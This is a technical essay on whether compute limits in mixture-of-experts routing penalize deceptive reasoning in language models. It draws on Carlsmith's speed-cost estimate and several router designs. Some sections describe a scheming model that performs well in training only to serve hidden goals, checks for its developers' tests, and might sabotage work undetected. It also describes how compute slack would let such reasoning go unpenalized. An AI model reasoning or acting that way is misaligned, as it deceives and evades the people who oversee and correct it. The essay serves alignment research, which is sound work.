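The Lagrangian describes the best allocation, but gradient descent never computes λ. The architecture gives every network that training can reach the same budget, so training needs neither λ nor an extra loss term to enforce the limit. Scarcity still influences training, because the gradient can move a unit from doing something useless towards doing something useful.

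Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analysed a network simple enough to show this, in which several prediction tasks share one layer of neurons. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the amount of variation it explains in the task's target. The best network with N neurons keeps the N features with the highest utility, and its loss is the sum of the utilities of the features it drops.

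The simplest case has one neuron and two features, one with a utility of 0.3 and one with a utility of zero. The neuron can represent either feature or a mixture, which an angle θ describes: 0° is the useful feature alone and 90° the useless one alone. The loss and its derivative are

$$L = 0.3\,\sin^2\theta, \qquad \frac{dL}{d\theta} = 0.3\,\sin 2\theta$$

At 45° the loss is 0.15 and the derivative is 0.3, so gradient descent reduces the angle and turns the neuron towards the useful feature. The formula has no term that penalizes the useless feature, so representing it raises the loss only by displacing a useful one.

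If the useful feature also had zero utility, the loss and the derivative would be zero at every angle, and the neuron could represent a useless feature indefinitely. The same would happen if a second neuron already represented the useful feature. The scarcity argument therefore holds only if the budget is full, meaning that some job would still benefit from more computation.

The view also requires that the model can reassign computation from one job to another. This is not always possible. For instance, a neuron in a late layer cannot supply a result that an earlier layer needs.

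Finally, gradient descent needs a path along which the loss keeps falling. At exactly 90° the loss is at its highest, 0.3, and the derivative is zero, but this is a small obstacle because a slight disturbance would start the neuron turning. Each small turn then frees some capacity, which is reused at once. The obstacle would be larger if a model had to replace a long algorithm with a short one before it could use the freed units. The replacement alone would leave the loss unchanged, as in the cap view, so there would be no gradient toward it.

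It is less clear how training would remove deceptive reasoning, because this reasoning leads the model to perform well during training. Removing it without supplying another motive would raise the loss. Carlsmith suggests that once the conclusion "do well in training" produces good behaviour, gradient descent might fix that conclusion in place and remove the goals that first led to it.

### Carlsmith's estimate

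Carlsmith gives a numerical example of how much computation the extra reasoning uses. He imagines a network that runs once from input to output, with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 steps that must happen in order. A deceptive model needs at least ten steps of instrumental reasoning to conclude that performing well in training serves its real goal, and only then starts trying to perform well. Ten steps out of 10,000 is 0.1% of the computation that could otherwise go towards performance. He credits this kind of argument to Paul Christiano.

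The estimate depends heavily on depth. Carlsmith mentions that GPT-4 supposedly had about 120 layers. At his ratio of about ten steps per layer, that would be 1,200 steps, and the deduction would take up about 0.8% of them.

Carlsmith compares this lost computation with an advantage that a deceptive model might have. Many different goals would lead a model to perform well in training for strategic reasons, so training could settle on one that is easy to represent. Fewer goals would make a model honest, and those might be more complex. He assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most 0.0001% of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model. The deceptive model would thus save at most 0.0001% of the parameters but lose 0.1% of the computation, a share at least a thousand times larger. He thinks it would be strange, without some further argument, to expect the saving in parameters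 to matter more.

In another calculation, Carlsmith supposes that both models already represent all the relevant concepts and need only a label to specify which one is the goal. A 50-bit label can distinguish 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about a million billion. At one parameter per bit, an honest goal of average complexity would need at most 50 more parameters than the simplest goal, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

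These percentages are shares of different resources, so comparing them requires knowing how each resource affects the loss. If the loss falls as a power of each, giving up a small share of a resource raises the loss by that share times the exponent. The saving in parameters would then outweigh the serial steps given up only if the exponent for parameters were more than a thousand times the exponent for serial steps. That seems unlikely, but Carlsmith has no measurement of the trade-off and invites others to attempt a more rigorous version.

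Carlsmith's figure covers only the decision to perform well. A deceptive model would also have to check whether it had a chance to act on its real goal, without falling for tests its developers had set up. If it sabotaged work during training, it would need further computation to avoid detection. Carlsmith expects the checks to be harder than the initial decision and sabotage to be harder still, though a deceptive model would not have to sabotage anything.

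He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy" and gives several reasons why the true figure could be lower. The model could cache the conclusion, although it would probably still have to repeat the checks. It might also do the extra reasoning in parallel with its work on the task.

Parallel work matters especially for expert layers because Carlsmith's estimate measures depth, whereas k limits only the number of operations. If the deduction took ten steps but used only 1% of the network's width at each step, it would use 0.001% of the operations, a hundredth of Carlsmith's 0.1%. The other 99% of the width could work on the task at the same time. His estimate is therefore better evidence for a price on depth than for a price on the computation that top-k routing fixes.

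### What a small diversion would do to the loss

An illustrative model, not fitted to any data, can turn a share of computation into a change in loss. Suppose that a network has a budget of B units and diverts s of them from prediction, and that its loss is a power law in the remainder:

$$L(s) = \frac{A}{(B-s)^{\beta}}, \qquad \frac{L(s)}{L(0)} = \Bigl(1-\frac{s}{B}\Bigr)^{-\beta} \approx 1 + \frac{\beta s}{B}$$

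A is a constant, and β determines how steeply the loss falls with computation. With β = 0.05, doubling the budget lowers the loss by about 3.4%. If B is 10,000 and s is 10, as in Carlsmith's example, the loss rises by 0.05 × 10/10,000, or 0.005%. For a loss of 2, the increase is 0.0001, and the shadow price, βL/B, is 0.00001 per unit.

The price is positive but small, because a power law with a low exponent is nearly flat at large budgets. It would be smaller still if part of the loss came from uncertainty in the text itself, which no amount of computation can remove. If half the loss were irreducible and β described only the other half, the diversion would raise the total loss by 0.0025%.

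Now suppose the loss stops improving at 9,000 units because more computation wouldn't help the network learn anything else from the data. The last 1,000 units of a 10,000-unit budget are then slack, so the price at that budget is zero.

| Units diverted from a budget of 10,000 | Rise in loss if every unit helps | Rise in loss if only 9,000 units help |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 0 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0 |
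| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0 |
| 5,000 | 3.5% | 3.0% |

In the version with slack, a deceptive model could use a hundred times as much computation for instrumental reasoning as Carlsmith assumes without increasing its loss. The loss would rise only once that reasoning took up units needed for prediction.

Slack can also result from training that isn't thorough enough to respond to small differences. Carlsmith thinks other factors, such as how early a developer stops training, could easily outweigh a 0.1% difference in computation. This fits the illustrative model. If the loss fell with the length of training by the same power law, ending a run of 100,000 steps 100 steps early would raise the loss by the same 0.005%. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a later post that quotes Carlsmith's estimate, guesses that speed costs don't matter for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero,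 because its training left too much slack.

A small effect on the loss can still change a network if it persists. In the model of Huang and colleagues, a feature that no task needs has zero utility, so any feature with positive utility can eventually displace it, even if the task it serves is rare. How long this takes depends on the difference in utility. In their experiments, sufficiently wide networks learned a task that made up only 0.25% of the data. Whether training would reclaim ten wasted steps may therefore depend less on the size of the loss difference than on whether the gradient consistently points towards a better use for them.

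Slack can also vary between tokens. *Deception I ain't got time for that*, a post written under Hubinger's guidance, distinguishes a limit on the computation available for any one input from a preference for low average computation. A limit may not penalize a program that misbehaves only on easy inputs, because those inputs leave some of the maximum unused. Top-k routing has this weakness because it gives every token the same number of experts. If one token needs all 10,000 units for the best prediction and another needs only 6,000, a model could divert 4,000 units on the easier token without making its prediction worse. Those units would have a price of zero even if the average price across tokens were positive.

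The same post describes how a developer could use a limit to favour programs that need less computation, by starting with a small network and training successively larger ones until one performs well enough. For an expert model, that could mean separate training runs with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. According to the post, this approach is uncompetitive because it requires so much retraining. The selection would also happen between runs rather than within one.

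### Competition for capacity in trained networks

Several studies support the premise that jobs inside a network compete, although they mostly measure competition for neurons or parameters rather than operations. Huang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. In a small example of their theory, task A makes up 85% of the data and task B 15%, and each has one feature that explains a variance of 1 and another that explains 0.25. Weighting variance by data share gives utilities of 0.85 and 0.2125 for A's features, and 0.15 and 0.0375 for B's. A network with two neurons represents both of A's features and learns nothing about B. A third neuron would represent B's main feature and lower the loss by 0.15, so 0.15 is the shadow price of a neuron at that width. A fourth would lower the loss by another 0.0375, and a fifth would not lower it further.

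Their experiments with 32 simultaneous tasks followed this order. Narrow networks used their neurons for the frequent tasks, even though they were large enough to learn any one rare task if trained on it alone. When the researchers held back a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presented its examples in one batch, a narrow network learned a little but lost it as updates for the frequent tasks resumed. A wide network retained enough to build on when the task next appeared.

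Huang and colleagues then trained open OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks. When the tasks were rare, only the larger models learned them. In a 20-million-parameter model, the gradient from ordinary text overlapped erratically with the direction needed to learn the rare task (cosine similarity 0.10 ± 0.09). In a 1-billion-parameter model, the average overlap was close to zero.

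This supports the scarcity view for small networks but suggests that the pressure weakens as networks grow. Once the frequent tasks have enough neurons, their gradients become weak and no longer overwrite other features. A feature that serves no task might then survive too, if no remaining task needs its neurons. Huang and colleagues note that they did not test larger language models or models trained for unusually long, so it is unclear whether a current model with hundreds of billions of parameters still lacks space for some useful features.

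Competition also doesn't guarantee an efficient allocation. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes small language models trained on the same kind of text in several encodings. A model could save capacity by translating all the encodings into one internal form and learning the content once. The models quickly learned to translate between encodings when the training data included translations, but in most settings this barely changed the final loss, and the encodings continued to compete for capacity. Capacity seemed to go to the data with the most recognizable structure, not simply to the most frequent data or the data with the highest loss.

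This is evidence against a strong version of the scarcity argument. The models were short of capacity and had learned the main component of a more economical solution, but training didn't produce that solution. At least one of the models had only 14.7 million parameters, and larger ones may do better. But the result shows that a positive shadow price is not enough to produce the economical solution unless training can reach it from the wasteful one.

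Direct evidence from expert models is limited. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) models how training an expert model on several kinds of data, or modalities, affects its performance on each. It replaces the model's size N with an effective size for modality m:

$$N_{\text{eff}}^{(m)} = N\,e^{\,c_m(1-h_m)}$$

Here $h_m$ is that modality's share of the training mixture. The other modalities reduce the effective size when $c_m$ is negative and increase it when $c_m$ is positive. With $c_m = -0.5$ and $h_m = 0.6$, for example, the effective size is about 82% of the actual size. The formula therefore allows for competition without assuming that it dominates. When $c_m$ is negative, the added loss shrinks as the model grows, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that competition fades with size.

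Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, studied very small expert models that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. In these models, a feature competes for space only with features routed to the same expert. In one comparison, an ordinary model with six hidden dimensions represented ten of 20 features. A model with three experts of two dimensions each represented eight, although only one expert ran on each input. Total capacity depended on the dimensions of all the experts, not just those that ran.

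The researchers also compared models with equal active parameters. With two features and one hidden dimension per expert, the ordinary model did not represent the second feature when features were often present. The expert models were much more likely to represent it, because the additional experts relieved the shortage of room without increasing computation per input.

In an ordinary network, each neuron provides both storage and computation, so a shortage of neurons is a shortage of both. Top-k routing separates the two, since the total number of experts, N, sets the storage and the number active per token, k, sets the computation. Most experiments on competition for capacity are therefore weaker evidence for a price on active computation, because storage may have been the scarce resource. Measuring how much an additional active expert helps would test for that price more directly.

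Routing could also make scarcity uneven across the experts in a layer. A circuit for instrumental reasoning would displace little if it sat in an expert with few useful features to represent, even if the other experts were crowded. Load-balancing losses equalize the number of tokens each expert receives, but not the number of features it needs to represent. Chaudhari and colleagues caution that their results come from toy models with synthetic data, mostly with k = 1, and may not carry over to large language models.

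### More from each unit, or fewer units

If its conditions hold, the scarcity argument supports the view that training pushes a model to get more from each unit of computation. Suppose a model finds a way to do a job with 200 units instead of 300. If the budget is full and the model can use the 100 spare units elsewhere, the loss falls by about 0.001 at the illustrative price of 0.00001 per unit. Training then favors the shorter algorithm for that job, although the loss doesn't measure the algorithm's length.

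The argument does not show that training favors using fewer units in total. A positive price means another unit would lower the loss, so the best allocation uses the whole budget. The 100 units saved on one job go to another, and the total stays at 10,000. If the developer raised the budget to 11,000, training would tend to use the extra 1,000 too.

A real penalty on computation can make it best to use less than the full budget. Suppose the loss is 2 at 10,000 units and follows the same power law with β = 0.05, but the training objective also adds 0.00002 for each unit used. The last unit of the budget lowers the loss by only 0.00001, which is less than the penalty it adds. The best choice is then about 5,170 units, with a prediction loss of about 2.07. Without the penalty, the best choice is to use all 10,000. Scarcity alone can make the model redistribute its computation but never reduces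 the total.

Scarcity doesn't always favour shorter reasoning on a single job either. An algorithm that takes 300 units is better than one that takes 200 if its greater accuracy lowers the loss by more than 0.001. The pressure works against reasoning only if its computation could contribute more elsewhere, so long reasoning can survive. A deceptive model's detour through its real goal would be at a disadvantage if a direct motive produced the same behaviour with fewer units, the freed units had another use, and gradient descent could make the exchange in small steps. If the detour used only units that prediction didn't need, a fixed k would create no pressure to remove it.

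## The view that a price needs a variable number of experts

Adding λk to the loss has no effect in a top-k model, because k is a constant. The third view generalizes from this that computation can shape what a model learns only if the number of experts can change during training, and only if training penalizes each expert used or sets a target for how many run. The view draws on two bodies of work that are rarely combined. Alignment researchers have proposed penalties on computation without working out how they would apply to experts. Engineers have built routers that run different numbers of experts on different tokens, but to save computation, not to discourage deception.

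### Penalties proposed for alignment

In 2022, a researcher whom Hubinger mentored reviewed the arguments about speed priors and listed three quantities that a developer could penalize in the loss: the total size of a network that grows during training, the average number of activations (the numbers that a network's units output) in a forward pass over a set of tasks, and an estimate of the network's depth as a circuit. All three rest on the conjecture that if a set of tasks doesn't require deception, then among the programs that perform equally well on it, the one that needs the least computation is not deceptive. The researcher offered no proof and warned that ideas about abstract programs and circuits may not apply to neural networks.

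Top-k routing keeps all three quantities constant within a training run, so a penalty on any of them would have zero gradient, just as λk does. The proposal about size avoids this problem by assuming a network that can grow.

A penalty on activations could also vary with k constant if it counted only nonzero activations, because an expert can leave many of its hidden units at zero. A smooth version of this penalty would favor algorithms that use few hidden units, although the hardware would still execute every multiplication. The third view is therefore too strong as a claim about every possible penalty on computation, but more plausible as a claim about the number of experts.

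*Deception I ain't got time for that* suggested making depth variable by letting the network answer at an intermediate layer, with a higher loss the later it answers. The objection in the 2022 review was that this only finds the shallowest adequate part of one network, and that deceptive reasoning could happen in the lower layers. The same objection applies to a penalty on routed experts, since attention and shared experts would remain unpenalized.

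### Null experts

The simplest way to vary the number of experts is to keep top-k selection and add slots that do nothing. In *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity*, Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues (2026) use a router that scores N real experts and one null expert, whose output is zero. The layer makes M copies of the null score, applies the softmax to all N + M scores, and selects the k highest. Of those k, it runs only the real experts and rescales their weights to sum to one. If all k are null copies, the token receives only the shared expert's output.

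Suppose k is 4, the best real experts have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the null score is 1.5. The four highest scores are 3, 2 and two copies of 1.5, so two real experts run. With a null score of 2.5 only one would run, and with a null score of −1 all four would. The null score therefore works as a threshold that can differ from token to token.

The load-balancing loss controls how many real experts pass the threshold on average. It now covers all N + M slots and pushes them towards equal shares of the assignments. Real experts then receive a fraction ρ = N/(N + M) of the total. A developer who has chosen ρ can solve for the number of null copies:

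$$M = N\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

With 64 real experts and ρ = 0.5, M is 64, and a top-8 router runs an average of four real experts per token. With ρ = 0.25, M is 192 and the average falls to two.

The gradient shows how this differs from a penalty. Let q be the fraction of assignments that currently go to real experts, and suppose the real experts share them equally. Let P be the total probability that the router gives to real experts on one token. Applying the gradient of the ordinary balancing loss to the larger pool gives, for the null score $s_0$,

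$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{balance}}}{\partial s_0} = \frac{\alpha(N+M)}{T}\,P(1-P)\left(\frac{1-q}{M}-\frac{q}{N}\right)$$

The last bracket is zero when q equals ρ. If the layer runs more real experts than that, the bracket is negative, so gradient descent raises the null score and fewer real experts run. If the layer runs fewer, gradient descent lowers the null score and more of them run. The balancing loss therefore pushes computation towards a target from either direction, whereas a penalty on computation would only push it down.

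The prediction loss does not directly affect the null score. Rescaling removes that score from the real experts' weights, so a small change in it leaves the output the same unless it changes which experts run. The prediction loss can still raise one real expert's score above the threshold while lowering another's, and it can change the router's input vector. Kilian and colleagues attribute the model's allocation of computation to task performance alone, so the loss presumably affects that allocation in one of these indirect ways.

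### What models do with an average budget

Kilian and colleagues started with ordinary Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, converted their feed-forward parts into 64 experts, and trained them on a mixture of images and text. They compared designs with the same expected computation. One ran two real experts on every token. Others selected three, four or eight slots per token (or twelve, for the smaller model only), with enough null copies to keep the expected number of real experts at two. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, or about 52 billion tokens.

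A router with null experts can reproduce fixed top-k routing. For example, a top-4 router with ρ = 0.5 could select two real experts and two null copies for every token, which would give the same output as a top-2 layer. Its lowest achievable loss is therefore no higher than the top-2 layer's, and any improvement has to come from giving some tokens more computation and others less.

Training loss fell with each increase in the share of null slots, at both model sizes, but the average score on ten benchmarks peaked near ρ = 0.5 and then declined. At ρ = 0.25, it was lower than without null experts. In a longer comparison, on 209 billion tokens, the larger model with eight slots and ρ = 0.5 beat the version that used four real experts for every token. All three averages rose, from 69.8 to 71.9 for counting tasks, from 85.9 to 87.2 for reading text in images, and from 70.6 to 71.2 for general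 questions. These gains are modest and come from single runs.

Kilian and colleagues blame the decline at low ρ on their router rather than on uneven computation itself. Many null copies in the softmax leave little probability for the real experts, which could weaken the training signal for distinguishing them. The threshold also becomes sensitive to small changes in score, so running all or none of the experts is more stable than running two or three. And the router can satisfy the balancing loss by using more null slots, without getting better at choosing among real experts. The routing data fit this account, but the experiments don't separate the three causes. Hubinger's concern about speed priors suggests another explanation, that the model cuts computation where doing so barely raises the training loss but lowers benchmark scores.

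The models moved computation from images to text, although nothing in the training objective distinguished the two. Without null experts, image tokens received 74% of the expert computation, matching their share of the tokens. In the design with twelve slots, they received 36%. (The body of the paper gives slightly different numbers, which imply a fall from 78% to 40%.) Within each kind of data, blank image regions and predictable words received less computation than informative ones. The same image also received less computation overall when the prompt asked about a specific part of it.

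In the twelve-slot design, more than 60% of tokens ran no real expert. Real experts filled about 4% of the slots on image tokens and 19% on text tokens, or roughly 0.5 and 2.3 experts per token. The average, weighted by token counts, is about one real expert per token, half the design's target. Either the tokens in this measurement needed less computation than the training average, or the layer had fallen below its budget. In the second case, the reduced computation could explain part of the lower benchmark scores. Kilian and colleagues describe the target as a soft constraint, which the balancing loss encourages but doesn't enforce.

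### LongCat-Flash's controller

LongCat-Flash, which the Chinese company Meituan released in 2025, sets its average through router biases instead of a loss over null slots. The model stores 560 billion parameters and uses 27 billion on an average token, according to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ID Balancing*, reproduce the rule that updates the bias $b_i$ of each real expert after a batch:

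$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \mu\left(\frac{k_e}{kN} - \frac{n_i}{kT}\right)$$

Here k is the number of slots that the router fills for each token, $k_e$ is the target average number of real experts among them, $n_i$ is the number of tokens out of T that expert i received, and μ sets the step size. The biases of the null experts stay fixed.

Take a layer with eight real experts, four slots per token, a target of two real experts and a batch of 1,000 tokens. Each real expert should receive 250 tokens. If the layer runs 2.4 real experts per token, they receive 300 on average. An expert with 400 tokens has its bias lowered by 0.0375μ, while one with 200 has it raised by 0.0125μ. These differences balance the load, as in other models with router biases. But the average bias also falls, by 0.0125μ, and this part controls computation. Averaging the rule over the real experts isolates it:

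$$\text{average change in } b_i = \frac{\mu}{kN}\left(k_e - \bar{k}\right)$$

where $\bar{k}$ is the number of real experts that ran on an average token. When this number is above the target, the real experts lose ground to the null experts on average, although an underused expert can still gain some. A token whose router scores strongly favor real experts tends to keep them, while one with nearly equal scores is more likely to switch to a null slot.

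If the null experts are removed, $\bar{k}$ and $k_e$ both equal k, and the average change is zero. The same rule then balances the load and has no effect on computation. Jin and colleagues, who study fixed top-k routing, subtract the average bias after every update because shifting every expert's bias equally doesn't change which experts run. In LongCat-Flash, that subtraction would disable control of the budget. This is the clearest support for the third view in any of the designs. The price on the number of experts dropped out of Han and Zhong's formula because it applied equally to every expert, but it matters once some slots are exempt.

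The controller is not part of the loss, so it affects what the model learns only indirectly. When a null slot replaces an expert for a token, the prediction loss trains the remaining experts to predict well without it. But being able to predict well with fewer experts on every token would bring no benefit, because the controller would raise the biases until the average number of experts returned to its target.

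LongCat-Flash's null experts return their input unchanged instead of returning zero. Kilian and colleagues tried this variant and abandoned it. Mixing copies of the input with the output of real experts dilutes that output, so tokens tended to use all real experts or none. In some runs, the model stopped using real experts for virtually all image tokens within the first few hundred steps. This met the target for average computation but left the images to attention and the separate image encoder. A target for the average doesn't determine which tokens get less computation, and early in training the easiest reductions may be bad ones.

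### A penalty on expert weights

*ReMoE* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2024) replaces top-k selection with a ReLU function, which sets an expert's weight to its score if the score is positive and to zero otherwise. An expert runs only if its weight is above zero. Each weight is independent of the others, so a token can use any number of experts, including none.

Wang and colleagues report that such a router often activates more experts than the budget allows, because this increases the model's capacity. We would expect this if the shadow price is positive and nothing penalizes the extra experts. They therefore add an L1 penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of a token's expert weights, averaged over tokens and layers. An L1 penalty grows in proportion to the size of each weight, so its gradient pushes every positive weight down with the same strength. It has no effect on weights that are already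 zero.

A penalty on expert weights can switch an expert off. Suppose that three experts would have weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 if the model were trained on prediction alone, and that prediction loss rises by half the square of any deviation from these values. A penalty of 0.1 per unit of weight moves the best values to 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The third expert stops running, and prediction loss rises by about 0.011 in total. The third weight shrinks to zero gradually, and each small step lowers the penalty. Scarcity under a fixed k offers no such gradual path when the model must replace a long algorithm whole before it frees any computation for other uses.

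The penalty depends on the size of the weight, which is an imperfect proxy for computation. An expert with a weight of 0.01 executes as many operations as one with a weight of 0.4, but adds only a fortieth as much to the penalty. A model could also divide an expert's weight by ten and multiply the parameters of its last layer by ten. This would reduce the expert's penalty by 90% without changing the output or saving any computation.

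Wang and colleagues close this loophole by tying λ to the number of experts that run. λ starts at 0.00000001. After each training step, they multiply it by 1.2 if the average number of active experts is above the target and divide it by 1.2 if the number is below. After 100 consecutive increases, λ would be about 0.8. In their experiments, the model began by running most of its experts, dropped to the target within roughly the first 100 of 60,000 steps, and stayed close to it. During the long final phase, λ rose slowly while the weights shrank, and their product hardly changed. This is consistent with the model reducing its weights without running fewer experts, though other explanations are possible.

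The adjustment makes the penalty act as a budget. If the model found a way to predict equally well with half as many experts, the average would fall below the target, and the procedure would reduce λ until the average rose back to it. With eight experts and an average of one per token, ReMoE scored slightly higher than ordinary top-k routing over seven tasks, at 40.03% compared with 39.67%.

ReMoE also gives the clearest comparison with load balancing. In the final version, Wang and colleagues multiply each weight in the penalty by the expert's popularity relative to the target, which they note gives the same formula as the usual balancing loss. Under top-k routing, the softmax probabilities sum to one, so if all experts are equally popular, the loss is the same whatever probabilities the router assigns. It therefore only balances load. With ReLU, the weights can sum to anything, and the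 loss falls as they shrink, so it also penalizes computation.

For this reason, they argue, a developer cannot keep λ constant in ReMoE, because the penalty would drive all the weights to zero. The example with three experts suggests that this need not happen, because an expert keeps running if it improves prediction by more than its penalty. But a developer would have to find a λ high enough to have an effect and low enough to leave the experts running, and the best value could change during training.

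### A penalty with a fixed coefficient

Zhuang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LD-MoLE*, did use a constant coefficient. They fine-tuned existing language models by adding eight small experts to each of the layers they adapted, while the original parameters stayed frozen. Their router converts the scores $u_i$ into weights with a threshold τ:

$$p_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{u_i-\tau}{1-\kappa}\right)$$

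A small extra network computes κ for each token, and τ is the value that makes the weights sum to one. Higher values of κ concentrate the weight on fewer experts. With scores of 1, 0.6 and 0.2, the weights are about 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13 at κ = −1, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0 at κ = 0. At κ = 0.7, only the first expert runs. At least one expert always runs, whereas a ReLU router can leave a token with none.

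Because the formula is explicit, Zhuang and colleagues can calculate the lowest κ at which no more than k experts run. In the example, it is −0.2 for k = 2. Their sparsity loss is the amount by which κ falls short of this value. A token with κ = −1 has a loss of 0.8, and gradient descent pushes κ up until the third expert stops running. The loss is then zero, so reducing two experts to one does not lower it further.

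They tested this loss on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a limit of two experts. It reduced the number of experts per token, mostly in the higher layers, while the lower layers continued to use many. Average accuracy over five tasks fell as the coefficient rose:

| Coefficient of the sparsity loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84.56% |
| 0.01 | 84.02% |
| 0.1 | 83.66% |
| 1 | 83.11% |

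One of the five tasks went against the trend and did best with the strongest penalty, at 88.69% compared with 87.72% without it. The total drop in accuracy of 1.45 points is small, and it is what one would expect from a real penalty on computation, which makes a model give up some accuracy to run fewer experts. These results come from fine-tuning, where the full original model still runs on every token and the experts are small additions to it, so they are weak evidence of how a penalty would affect a model trained with it from the start. Zhuang and colleagues also switched off the sparsity loss for their main comparisons with other routers.

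Their balancing loss, like that of Teng and colleagues, does not divide the token counts by k. When the number of experts per token can vary, the loss therefore rises with the average number, even if all experts are used equally. Its gradient under equal use is still zero, so it does not push the model to use fewer experts, although the rising value resembles a penalty on computation.

### Caps, budgets and penalties

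The designs fall into three classes. A hard cap limits the number of experts each token can use, and training cannot change it. An average budget lets that number vary between tokens but pushes the mean towards a target. A compute penalty increases the loss with each additional expert and sets no target.

| Design | Experts that can run on a token | What acts on the number | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
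| Ordinary top-k routing | Always k | Nothing | Hard cap |
| Null experts (Kilian and colleagues) | 0 to k | The balancing loss raises or lowers the null score | Average budget, with a hard cap at k |
| LongCat-Flash | 0 to k | A controller raises or lowers the average bias of the real experts | Average budget, with a hard cap at k |
| ReMoE | 0 to N | A penalty on weights, with a coefficient that follows a target | Average budget |
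| LD-MoLE with its sparsity loss | 1 to N | A penalty with a fixed coefficient whenever more than k experts run | Compute penalty above k |
| LD-MoLE without it | 1 to N | No charge or target | None of the three |

The router proposed in *DynaMoE* (Gülmez, 2026) runs a fixed number of experts per token, although the paper describes the number as dependent on the input. The router runs every expert whose weight exceeds a chosen percentile of that token's own weights, and a fixed percentile of eight distinct values always leaves the same number above it. At the 70th percentile, with the usual interpolation, three experts run on every token. By this definition the design is another hard cap, and it has no penalty or balancing loss that could act on the number.

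A two-token example shows how the classes differ. Let the loss be 4/c on a hard token and 1/c on an easy one, where c is the computation each receives, treated as continuous. A hard cap of 3 units per token gives a total loss of 4/3 + 1/3, or about 1.67. Extra computation would reduce the loss more on the hard token, where the shadow price is 0.44, than on the easy one, where it is 0.11. An average budget of 3 units per token lets the model move one unit from the easy token to the hard one. The hard token then gets 4 units and the easy token 2, the total loss falls to 1.5, and the shadow price is 0.25 for both. A fixed penalty of 0.25 per unit would lead to the same allocation.

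The budget and the penalty lead to different amounts of computation when the model improves. Suppose it learns a better algorithm for the hard token, so that the loss there also becomes 1/c. Under the fixed penalty of 0.25, the best choice is now 2 units for each token, and total computation falls from 6 units to 4. Under the average budget, each token gets 3 units, so the total stays at 6 and the shadow price drops to 0.11. A designer could reduce the total further, to 2 units, by raising the fixed penalty to 1, but this would increase the prediction loss.

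Top-k routing cannot move spare computation from an easy token to a hard one, which weakens the argument about deception. An average budget removes this weakness. Experts that run on an easy token are then unavailable to a hard one, so the budget penalizes extra reasoning wherever it occurs. The penalty still disappears if the budget exceeds what all the tokens together can use. It also applies only to whole experts, so an algorithm that needs half of an expert's hidden units incurs the same penalty as one that needs them all. Extra reasoning that fits into an expert already running on the token incurs no penalty.

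The third view is right that a variable number of experts makes new kinds of pressure possible, but variation alone does not make a model use less computation. As Li observes, letting the number vary means that the active budget has to be controlled in some new way. Most designs do this by setting a target, which lets developers plan their hardware and compare models at equal computation. To make total computation respond to more efficient algorithms, a developer would have to fix the penalty coefficient in advance and accept whatever amount of computation resulted from training.

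## Whether models use fewer experts when extra ones are free

One way to test the three views is to let a model leave some of its experts unused, with no reward except a lower prediction loss. If training favours less computation in general, the model should use fewer experts even when the extra ones are harmless or slightly useful. If computation is scarce, the model should keep every expert that improves its predictions. If the budget is only a cap, training does not reduce the number of experts for its own sake. A fall in the number would not be enough to show that training favours less computation, because a model may also drop an expert whose output makes its predictions worse.

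### Weighting functions that can reach zero

In an ordinary top-2 layer, softmax gives both selected experts a positive weight, however small. In *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026) compared softmax with three functions that can give a selected expert a weight of exactly zero. They trained models of 300 million and 1 billion parameters, with 26 or 27 experts in each of four expert layers and k = 2. At each size, the models had the same data, random seed and load-balancing loss, and differed only in the function that turns scores into weights. No term in the training objective depended on how many selected experts had a positive weight.

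The simplest of the three functions is sparsemax. It subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

$$p_i = \max(0,\ s_i - \tau)$$

τ is the value that makes the weights sum to one. (The formula that Zhuang and colleagues used in LD-MoLE reduces to this when κ is zero.) With scores of 1.2, 0.7 and 0, τ is 0.45 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If the highest score rises to 1.7, τ becomes 0.7 and the weights are 1, 0 and 0. The second expert drops out because the gap between the two highest scores has reached 1.

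The version of entmax the researchers used halves each score, subtracts a threshold and squares the result. It drops the second expert when the gap reaches 2. Normmax sets its threshold differently and gives more even weights to the experts it keeps, but like sparsemax, it drops the second expert at a gap of 1. Softmax never drops the second expert, however large the gap. In all four models, the layer picks the two experts with the highest weights and rescales those weights to sum to one.

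### How many experts contributed

The table gives the results for the 1-billion-parameter models, averaged over their four expert layers.

| Function | Gap at which the second expert drops out | Tokens with one contributing expert | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | None | 0% | 3.232 |
| Entmax | 2 | 0.05% | 3.240 |
| Sparsemax | 1 | 6.9% | 3.242 |
| Normmax | 1 | 21.3% | 3.244 |

The 300-million-parameter models ranked in the same order, with 0.3% for entmax, 9.6% for sparsemax and 23.1% for normmax. All these models could drop the second expert on any token, but most kept it on most tokens, and the entmax models almost always kept it.

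The way expert use changed during training is also hard to reconcile with a general preference for fewer experts. Early in training, all three functions dropped experts on some tokens. The entmax model then returned to almost exactly two contributing experts per token, while sparsemax and normmax levelled off at 1.93 and 1.79. A steady pressure towards less computation should have kept the entmax model's number down.

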